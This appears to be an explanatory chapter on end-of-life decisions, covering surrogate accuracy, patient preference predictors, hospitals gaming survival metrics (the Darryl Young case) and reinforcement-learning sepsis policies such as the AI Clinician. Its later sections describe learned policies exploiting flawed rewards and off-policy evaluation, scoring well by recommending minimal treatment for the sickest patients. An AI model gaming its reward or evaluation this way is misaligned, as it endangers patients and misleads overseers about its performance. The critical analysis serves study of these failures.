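Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a reply to Morrison and his colleagues, who had relied partly on a review that Sudore helped write. That review found no improvement in whether care matched patients' goals, but planning usually improved agreement between patients and surrogates and reduced surrogates' distress. A later trial, *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, tested planning with 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Planning improved the pairs' agreement about goals and lowered anxiety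 among surrogates whose relative died, but it did not reduce their depression or post-traumatic distress.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the results than about the purpose of planning. Sparing relatives some distress is a good reason to plan. But there is little evidence that planning gets patients the treatment they wanted, and an AI designer would need the records from planning to help do that.

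Patients can also receive less care than they wanted. In *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes*, Glass, Wang and colleagues (2021) surveyed the next of kin of 715 members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, who had died aged 65 or over. The relatives reported that 84% of the patients had completed a directive and 89% had received care that met their wishes. Relatives were more likely to report too little care (14.1%) than too much (3.4%). Among patients who had wanted everything possible done, 21.1% had received too little. Unwanted treatment was concentrated among those who had intensive care: 37.9% of the patients who received CPR and 42.7% of those put on a ventilator had not wanted that treatment. The health system surveyed its own performance, and only 31% of the relatives it approached replied, so satisfaction may have been lower than these figures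 suggest.

### How often surrogates are right

Under American law, a surrogate is generally supposed to make the decision the patient would make if she could, a standard called substituted judgment. Researchers cannot check a surrogate's decision with an unconscious patient, so they describe imagined illnesses to people who are well enough to answer. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, and her heart stops. The patient says whether she would want CPR, and her surrogate separately guesses her answer.

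*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates guessed patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median accuracy of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%, in studies of imagined dementia and similar conditions.

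Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand has little effect on how accurately surrogates guess them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement overall, though one study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to better guesses. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, cites research suggesting that these discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the discussions may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

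Prince and colleagues put surrogates' error rate at between a third and a half. Tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so only the top of that range is as bad as chance. Some writers conclude that surrogates do no better than chance, which is wrong as a general claim.

Still, 68% can be less impressive than it looks. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always answered "refuse" would be right 75% of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called kappa:

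$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs who agreed, and $p_e$ is the share who would agree by chance, given how often each group said yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered treatments for a stroke. When asked whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, 96% of pairs gave the same answer. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so about 95.1% of pairs would have agreed by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. Agreement averaged 76.5% over four such questions. On the last question, about joining a type of drug trial, kappa was −0.02, so surrogates did no better than chance.

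Patients' wishes also change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable. A record that was accurate when it was made could therefore be out of date about as often as a surrogate's guess is wrong, though the comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and periods. So a signed form is not always better evidence of a patient's wishes than the judgment of a relative who has seen them recently.

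### Predicting wishes with software

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

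These scenarios were easier than average. Many also gave no probabilities, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the prospects sounded poor. The result supports the idea that most people care about the condition in which they would survive, but it is weak evidence for the 1% threshold. The prediction for the woman with the brain injury could depend on that threshold. If "probably never speak again" means a 5% chance that she will, the rule predicts that she would want treatment, but at 0.5% it predicts that she would not. The researchers wanted doctors to look first for evidence of the patient's own wishes, so her remark to her son would take priority.

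Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their 2014 proposal to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and wishes in hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues in Germany and Switzerland reported the first such predictor built with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to build three models that predicted whether each respondent would want CPR. One model used only demographic facts, another used information of the kind found in health records, and the third also used personal attitudes. All three predicted more accurately than the respondents' own partners,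 and the best was 70.6% accurate.

That test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's survey answer. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which uses a slightly different sample from the same survey, reports that 65.2% wanted CPR. Always predicting "yes" would be wrong about 35% of the time, and the best model would avoid only about one in six of those mistakes. Only 9.3% of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after CPR outside hospital. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely not to want CPR. A model could therefore predict a person's survey answer correctly but not what she would choose if she knew the odds.

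Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to build a more personal preference predictor by further training a language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. They would then ask the model what she would want. By April 2026 they had not finished a prototype. To show what may be possible, they cite a system that used interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions as each of them would, and scored about 85%. That score is the system's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the system would have matched about 68%.

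One small study has tested a language model on decisions about resuscitation. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to speak for them. Participants then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict, and agreed with the agent on 86.7% of the decisions. That rate is much higher than the usual figure for surrogates, but the participants had just told the agent what they wanted, while a surrogate in a real emergency may be relying on a conversation from years ago. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, which is a good reason to keep testing such agents.

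*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4's predictions on 50 synthetic patients, whose choices came from data modelled on real answers from people with a history of cancer. Such a test can show whether a model picks up a pattern of trade-offs, such as between survival and cost, but there is no actual patient to confirm that a prediction is right.

At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington is planning models that predict what patients would want, including whether they would want CPR. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, reported that the work was still conceptual in October 2025 and that Ahmad had enrolled no patients. Ahmad hoped for models that were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as accurate as surrogates. He planned to check the predictions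 with patients who recovered.

Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, told Belanger why that check could mislead. Some patients change their minds after life-saving treatment because they now know what it is like, so they cannot reliably report what they would have said before it. The patients most in need of a prediction have no surrogate and cannot communicate, and many will never be able to say whether the software was right. No one can ask a patient who died because the software predicted she would refuse treatment. More powerful models may predict better, but these answers would still be missing.

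Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had put a preference predictor into clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design, which they say repeats the faults of advance directives by producing a few general preferences and ignoring the setting, the timing and the people involved.

### Objections from autonomy

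Many philosophers object to population-based predictors even if they are accurate. If 90% of people with the injured woman's age, education and religion would refuse a ventilator, there is reason to expect that she would too, but the prediction isn't based on her own reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes this as a threat to autonomy, because decisions about a patient should reflect her values, not correlations with race, age or social position.

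Earp and colleagues offer their personalised model partly as an answer. Critics reply that it could not understand a patient's reasons and might default to the views most common in its original training data. Defaulting to common views would be worst for people with unusual convictions, such as Helga Wanglie as her husband described her. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem and want to test it. They also say that a model can be useful without understanding a patient's reasons. For instance, it might find an old email in which the patient, writing about a friend's father after a stroke, said that she would never want to be kept alive like that. This seems the most promising use of the software, because relatives can read the email and judge what she meant, but they cannot check a bare percentage.

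Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, points out that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, because of mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders cannot easily distinguish a patient who wanted CPR from one who did not trust the doctor enough to discuss it.

Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip that would save her life, although she very much wants to live. Earp and colleagues say software that predicts patients' wishes should follow her deeper values in such a case, even if she would have refused the drip. But tests so far have scored predictions against people's stated choices, so high accuracy would not prove that the software could follow deeper values.

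Families may care about who decides as well as what the decision is. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of predictors, and the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests and would not use one. Many thought surrogates should control how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The bioethicist Robert Truog told Belanger that he would want his wife or someone else who knew him well to decide for him. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave responsibility with people, but an exhausted relative may find it hard to reject a numerical prediction.

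### Putting wishes into an objective

Software meant to respect a patient's wishes needs more than a yes-or-no field for each treatment. "No ventilator" might mean never, or not for more than two weeks, or not if the patient will never recognise her children. Truog says the answer to whether a patient would want CPR is almost always "it depends". The software would need to record which outcomes the wish covers, how likely they must be for the wish to apply, and when and to whom the patient expressed it. If she has since said something different, the newer statement should usually count for more.

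Existing orders are a poor substitute for this information. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A system that treated a DNR order as a general wish for less treatment would make a further error, because a DNR order covers only CPR.

Most people never write an advance directive, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and the directives that exist often fail to cover the situation that arises. Software that penalises treatment only when it finds a recorded refusal will treat everyone else as having agreed to everything. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have no directive, and that 65% of those 80 would want CPR, as in the Swiss survey. Assuming that all 80 consent to CPR would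 be wrong for 28 of them, while assuming that they all refuse would be wrong for 52, who would lose their chance of survival.

When nobody knows a patient's wishes in an emergency, the usual practice of attempting CPR is sensible, and it gives doctors time to reach a surrogate. But acting without knowing those wishes becomes harder to justify as days pass and people have time to ask. Software should therefore store "unknown" separately from "yes", and prompt staff to look for a directive or call the family. The woman on the ventilator may have no form on file, but since the day she arrived, her son has been able to tell the doctors what she had said.

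## Hospitals judged on survival rates

After a heart transplant left Darryl Young in a vegetative state, his doctors planned his care around a survival statistic. He had named his sister Andrea to make medical decisions for him if he could not, but ten months passed before anyone at his hospital asked her what treatment he should have.

### The Darryl Young case

Young, a Navy veteran and former truck driver, had waited about three years for a heart. Surgeons at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey gave him one on 21 September 2018, but he suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. A year later ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published an account of his care based on medical records, interviews with relatives and eight current and former staff, and recordings of the transplant team's meetings.

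The hospital transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of those patients died within a year. That put one-year survival at 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. If Young had also died within the year, the figure would have fallen to 81.6%. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, could audit a programme whose survival rate fell too far below the rate expected for patients in their condition. If the audit found serious problems, the agency could stop paying for transplants there. More than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding in the previous decade, and most of them closed.

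At a meeting in April 2019, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, said of Young, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", the date of the next national report on transplant survival. Zucker advised against offering the family comfort care until September, a full year after the operation, and called his own advice "very unethical". When a colleague asked whether the family had wanted to stop treatment, Zucker said the team had refused them nothing but had not raised the subject. In July he told staff that the hospital's administration had agreed to house Young "indefinitely so that he doesn't become a mortality".

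Zucker's defence was that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". Closing a transplant programme can lead to deaths if its patients cannot get hearts elsewhere. But his defence holds only if this programme was safe enough to deserve saving, and it doesn't explain why Andrea Young could not know her brother's prognosis.

When a cardiologist finally asked her about the patient's treatment, in late July, the conversation lasted about ten minutes and did not cover his prognosis or the option of a do-not-resuscitate order. She asked for standard care to continue. Weeks later she was considering such an order but was not ready to have his ventilator removed. So better information might not have shortened his life, but it would have let her make the decision.

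ProPublica found signs that the statistic had influenced the care of at least three other patients. Yosry Awad came in for a routine biopsy two weeks before the first anniversary of his heart transplant, and doctors admitted him to treat high pressure in his heart. He was soon well enough to leave, according to three people familiar with his case, but the plan in his medical record was for him to stay through 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". A surgeon recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366 after surgery, went to a rehabilitation centre and died there the same day.

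The hospital said that excerpts from long medical discussions could mislead when taken out of context, and that the programme had met all regulatory guidelines. ProPublica reported that CMS opened an investigation within days of the story. In December 2019 CMS concluded that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious category of violation.

That finding concerned unsafe surgery, not the decision to prolong Young's life. According to ProPublica's account of the inspectors' reports, two heart transplant patients suffered neurological damage within a month of each other in spring 2018. After each operation, the hospital's own report recommended reviewing its blood-pressure monitoring equipment, but inspectors found no evidence of either review. Young's operation followed in September. The inspectors also found violations of patients' rights. In a case whose details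 matched Young's, doctors had written "overall prognosis is poor" in the record, but nothing showed that they had told the next of kin.

The hospital disputed the "immediate jeopardy" label and said the inspectors lacked the expertise to judge what had caused patients' complications. It also said staff had kept Young's family informed of his condition and options. Regulators lifted the label after the hospital changed some of its policies. Under its correction plans, staff who review the quality of transplants would report to hospital management instead of the programme's leaders. The hospital put Zucker on leave, and he no longer works there.

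Young died on 12 September 2022 without having woken up. His sister later sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. She alleges, according to ProPublica, that severely low blood pressure during surgery damaged his brain and that nobody asked whether he had an advance directive. The defendants had not yet answered in court when ProPublica's report appeared, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Its heart programme was still operating. One-year survival was below the national average for transplants performed there from January 2021 to June 2023.

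The 2018 figure alone was weak evidence of bad care. If every patient had a 91.5% chance of surviving the year, a programme with 38 patients would still lose six or more by chance about one year in ten, and seven or more about one year in 25. Yet the inspectors found real failures at the programme. The team was making the survival rate a worse guide to those failures by keeping Young alive for the sake of the statistic, as Goodhart's law would predict.

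### How the federal rules have changed

In 2004, a federal inspector general urged CMS to set survival standards for heart transplant centres and act against centres that missed them. *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) made survival a condition of Medicare approval and re-approval.

The agency dropped the requirement for re-approval in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency* (2019), but kept it for new programmes seeking approval. The change took effect that November. CMS had proposed it the day before Young's operation, so it was not a response to his case. The agency's reason, as reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *CMS finalized policy projected to save approximately 8 billion over 10 years*, was that the old rules had led some programmes to avoid certain patients, and that some usable organs had gone to waste.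 Transplant surgeons welcomed the decision in ASTS's *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019).

Hospitals still have reason to care about the one-year date. A federally funded registry continues to publish survival rates, and CMS said it would keep monitoring quality and investigating complaints. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance* describes two newer measures that the national transplant network has approved. The first follows transplanted organs for 90 days. The second runs from day 91 to one year after surgery and leaves out patients whose transplants failed earlier. Young's doctors were discussing his death eight months after surgery, and a death at that point would count against a programme on the second measure.

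Splitting the year into shorter periods may also make chance look like a pattern. The evaluation compares this to tossing a coin 365 times. Heads and tails will come out nearly even overall, but a shorter stretch can easily contain a run of one or the other. A small programme could look dangerous in one period because a few unrelated deaths fell close together.

### Looking for deaths just after day 30

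The recordings show what one hospital did. To find out whether other hospitals prolong treatment for the same reason, researchers have looked at deaths after surgery. Quality measures often count only deaths within 30 days of the operation. If doctors keep patients alive until that period ends and then withdraw treatment, deaths should rise soon after day 30.

Some clinicians suspected this was happening. The *CSAC Memo* (2015) from the National Quality Forum, an American organisation that endorses measures of care, acknowledged anecdotes about doctors who waited until day 30 to discuss withdrawing treatment. The developers of the measure under review left the problem to local ethics committees. In an appeal included in the Forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters*, the surgeon Margaret Schwarze objected that a 30-day measure gives equal credit for vastly different outcomes.

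In *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day* (2019), Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's death rate on days 26 to 30 with its rate on days 31 to 35, and found no statistically significant rise at any hospital. They also cite Hua and colleagues, who studied bypass surgery in Massachusetts and New York, two states that publish death rates, and found no increase immediately after day 30.

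The hospital-by-hospital test is much less reassuring than its size suggests. Because the researchers were testing 158 hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less before calling any rise significant. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. As the paper describes the method, each test ranked ten daily death rates, five from before the deadline and five from after it. The smallest p-value that such a test can give is

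$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.008$$

A hospital would get that value if all five later days were deadlier than all five earlier ones. Even that value is far from the threshold, so the test could not have identified any hospital, however sharply its deaths rose. The study's only other evidence is a survival curve for all patients combined, on which the researchers saw no dramatic change around day 30.

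An earlier study of heart surgery did find a change. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) analysed 595,089 admissions from 2005 to 2009 and looked for days on which the risk of dying in hospital shifted. The risk rose abruptly around day 30, with no clear medical explanation. They suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day measure but said that further studies were needed to establish the cause. The timing is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval ran from day 20 to day 35, and the measure could not explain a rise that began on day 20.

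Both national studies counted only deaths in hospital. They would miss a patient who moved to a nursing home on day 31 and died there, just as a count of hospital deaths would miss the Newark lung patient's death on day 366. Looking for a sudden rise in deaths in the week after the deadline also misses patients who survive well past it, however many there are. Young lived for almost three years after his anniversary, and Awad went home.

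Another type of measure counts every death before discharge, however late. The National Quality Forum memo quotes the argument that this removes any incentive to wait for day 30. But the measure also gives hospitals a reason to send dying patients elsewhere. One study in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that after hospitals' results became public, deaths in hospital fell for most conditions while deaths soon after discharge rose.

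The brain-injury software described earlier has a similar deadline at day 28, and a death on day 29 costs it nothing.

### Turning away high-risk patients

A survival target can also change whom doctors agree to treat, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that it prolongs treatment. New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons. Qiu and colleagues cite a 1999 survey of the state's surgeons as evidence that publication led to high-risk patients being denied operations.

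The wider record on bypass surgery is mixed. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* reports that deaths after the operation fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. The researchers found no evidence that high-risk patients had to leave the state or had less access to surgery. Some surgeons may still have refused patients whom their colleagues then accepted.

The evidence is clearer for angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries in the heart. KFF Health News describes a study comparing three states that published results (New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts) with seven neighbouring states that did not. Doctors in the reporting states did fewer angioplasties, particularly on the sickest patients, but death rates among those treated were no lower. In Massachusetts, the number of procedures began to fall after the state started publishing results in 2005.

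A change in the reporting rules offers better evidence of cause. Some heart-attack patients go into cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, and many die whatever doctors do. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2016) reports that, in a study of more than 45,000 such patients, doctors became much more likely to perform angioplasty once these cases no longer counted in the public reports. If doctors had been avoiding the procedure only because they thought it futile, excluding these patients should have made little difference.

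Publishing death rates may still save lives overall. The systematic review found 22 studies of its effect on mortality, nearly all in heart patients. Twelve reported an improvement, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results and one found a small increase in deaths. But a hospital's death rate after a procedure leaves out the patients it refused, so the rate improves whether a surgeon declines a hopeless operation or a risky one that might have worked.

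The same target can therefore push doctors towards both errors that the woman with the brain injury faces. They can protect the survival figures by refusing to operate on a patient who might die or, if they do operate, by keeping her alive afterwards.

### Changing how deaths are recorded

Hospitals can also improve their figures without changing anyone's treatment. British hospitals have used a standardised mortality ratio, which compares the number of deaths with the number a statistical model expects:

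$$\text{ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}$$

A mortality ratio above 100 means that a hospital had more deaths than expected. If the model adjusts for palliative care, coding more patients as palliative raises the expected number. For example, a hospital with 100 deaths and 90 expected deaths has a ratio of 111. If additional palliative codes raise the expected number to 105, the ratio falls to 95, even though the number of deaths is still 100.

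Qiu and colleagues report a drastic rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of UK deaths coded as palliative care, and treat it as evidence that hospitals were manipulating the mortality ratio. Some of the rise could also reflect better record-keeping or more patients receiving palliative care. Researchers cannot separate these explanations from a national trend alone; they would need to compare the codes with the care each patient received.

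The same paper cites reports that hospitals in the United States recorded heart patients as sicker than they were, or changed a diagnosis so that a case fell outside the measure. Inflated codes can mislead regulators, and software trained on these records would overestimate how often patients with severe diagnoses survive, because some of those patients were never that ill.

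## Treatment policies learned from patient records with survival as the reward

The best-known software that learned from hospital records how to treat patients is the AI Clinician, Imperial College London's system for sepsis. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its choices were better on average than those of the doctors who had treated the patients. The system is old, but a lot of later research copied its design, and newer systems share many of the problems that critics found in it.

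### How the AI Clinician works

Sepsis often makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician recommends both doses. Its developers built it in seven steps:

1. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database, and kept up to 72 hours of data from around the time each patient's sepsis began.
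2. They divided each record into four-hour steps and summarised 48 variables in each, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses.
3. A clustering program sorted the summaries into 750 patient states, so that patients in the same state had similar measurements.
4. They defined five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each was none, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had given.
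5. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and dropped any transition seen fewer than five times.
6. They set a reward of plus 100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, and minus 100 if not. Nothing else earned or lost points.
7. A standard algorithm then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

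The developers left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival.

The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step. The reward came at the end of a record that covered three days at most, so a death on day 5 and a death on day 80 carried the same penalty if the two records were equally long. This largely avoided the flaw in the diuretic system, which gained points by postponing a death for a week.

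The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Its developers tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, where patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy.

### What the reward prefers

If a share $s$ of patients survives, the expected return, ignoring the discount, is

$$J = 100s - 100(1-s) = 200s - 100$$

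Suppose that treatment A saves 40 of every 100 patients but leaves 30 of those 40 in a vegetative state, while treatment B saves 35, all of whom go home. A scores $200(0.40) - 100 = -20$ and B scores $200(0.35) - 100 = -30$. The system ranks A higher, although only 10 of every 100 patients go home after treatment A. A's score would be the same if all 40 survivors had recovered fully.

A choice between doses of fluid and vasopressor will rarely be that stark, but sepsis survivors differ greatly in how well they can think and move.

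The ICU-Sepsis benchmark uses an even simpler reward, 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the expected return is the survival rate. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released it in 2024 so that others could compare learning methods on the same simulated patients, which they based on the Boston records. About 78% of these patients survive when doses are chosen at random, and about 88% survive under the best possible policy. A learning method can therefore save at most about ten more patients per 100 than random dosing does.

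The score for random dosing is surprisingly high. Either the doses matter less than doctors think, or the simulated patients tolerate bad treatment better than real ones would. The second explanation seems likely, since doctors rarely give such treatment and the simulator therefore has few examples of the harm it does.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

Treatment policies learned with survival as the reward have often recommended too little treatment, although such a reward might seem likely to encourage overtreatment. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained policies on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. The researchers included three of the AI Clinician's developers.

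The recommendation made no clinical sense, but it followed from the data. Doctors treat the sickest patients aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway, so the records link high doses with death in this group. The records also contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated. With so little evidence about withholding treatment, the software may estimate that it is better than aggressive treatment, which has a known poor record.

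A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that patients in one very sick state have a 40% chance of survival whatever dose they receive. Hundreds received the usual high dose, so the software estimates its survival rate accurately. Doctors also tried ten unusual alternatives on five patients each. For any one alternative, the chance that at least four of the five survive is

$$5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.087$$

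The chance that at least one of the ten does this well by luck is $1 - 0.913^{10}$, or about 60%. Software that picks the highest estimate would then recommend a treatment that seems to save 80% of patients or more, although it saves 40%, like all the others. Requiring at least five cases, as the AI Clinician did, does little to prevent this error.

Doctors tend to give low doses to patients who look better than their measurements suggest. If the records do not capture what the doctors saw, the low dose may appear to be the reason these patients survived. This biases the software's errors towards undertreatment, whereas luck alone could make an unusually high dose look best as easily as an unusually low one.

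Gottesman and colleagues also produced overtreatment by limiting the software's treatment options. When it could choose only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, and a ventilator was the only help it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

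A better reward would not have solved the problem in either case. A reward that also counted quality of life would still depend on an unreliable estimate of what happens to very sick patients without treatment. With good evidence about those patients, even a reward based only on survival would have penalised leaving them untreated.

The recommendations also depended on how the software grouped patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point, and trained a policy each time. The later four policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so a patient's recommended treatment could depend on the random starting point. When the researchers used 200 states instead, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

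### Scoring a policy without using it

To judge a new policy without trying it on patients, developers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how the policy would have done. The most common method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and then averages the outcomes. The weight for one patient is

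$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at step $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would choose it. If the policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement makes the weight zero and removes the patient from the estimate.

The longer a patient's stay, the more chances doctors have to depart from the policy. If they choose the policy's action half the time at every step, their treatment matches the policy throughout for one in 16 patients with four steps and one in 8,192 patients with 13 steps.

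Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients for testing, but on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched more patients, but still only 167. If five of 25 patients die, the true death rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%, and the uncertainty is greater still because these patients were unusual.

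Under one version of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than every other policy tested, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment could count towards its score, most of whom had never needed either.

The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy to reduce the loss of data. They assumed that it would choose its recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, the factor that the policy contributes to a patient's weight is still about 2,400 times smaller for a disagreement than for a match.

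By this method, the doctors scored 56.9 in the test hospitals and the AI Clinician scored 84.5, on a scale from minus 100 to 100. Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps, over which the discount reduces a score to about 87% of its original value. With the discount removed, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of roughly 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in the test hospitals, and the AI Clinician's score corresponds to a rate between 1% and 2%. Without any correction for the discount, which would suit very short stays, the AI Clinician's score still corresponds to a death rate of only about 8%.

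Komorowski and colleagues wrote that even a small reduction in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that their system needed testing in real time. They did not claim that it would halve deaths, which would be one of the great advances in intensive care. But the size of the estimate suggests a problem with the evaluation, since they note in the same paper that 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed.

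Their other evidence was that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned policy and for two obviously bad ones, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. All three policies produced U-shaped graphs, and for vasopressors the graphs were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to have the best results when doctors follow it.

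*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a critical reassessment of the field, found similar problems on a larger scale. It ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, and the results varied greatly with the evaluation method and with how researchers set up the problem. In some experiments, choosing treatments at random beat the learned policies.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

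Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs had also outscored doctors in most of the 500 models the AI Clinician's developers had built. They asked how doing nothing for patients with sepsis could be better on average than treating them.

They tried to reproduce the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, with one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their version also scored better than doctors. But for one patient it recommended no treatment from about hour 20 to hour 35, when blood pressure was mostly below the recommended minimum.

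Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling and the reward. Some patients die despite excellent care, and those deaths count against the doctors. Under importance sampling, the same deaths hardly affect the software's score if it would have treated those patients differently. The software can therefore score well by choosing different treatments from the doctors in the hardest cases. Because the reward depends only on survival, the software also gets no direct credit for correcting low blood pressure.

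The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that their critics had used a different model on a different, sicker group of patients and then picked out a single case. That patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours without raising the dose much, so something relevant was probably missing from the record. The developers also said the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

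These are fair objections to treating the critics' patient as evidence about the original system. The reply on the no-drug policy is less reassuring. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the policy scored well because only the healthiest patients had received no drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it gave more vasopressor than doctors did. But it could have given more on average and still given the sickest patients too little. The explanation also implies that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care, an error that might have gone unnoticed if the policy had looked less absurd.

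The developers also said they had restricted the system to actions that doctors took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the action it recommended. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the share was 5% or less. A 5% threshold is low for a treatment that patients would receive as the best available.

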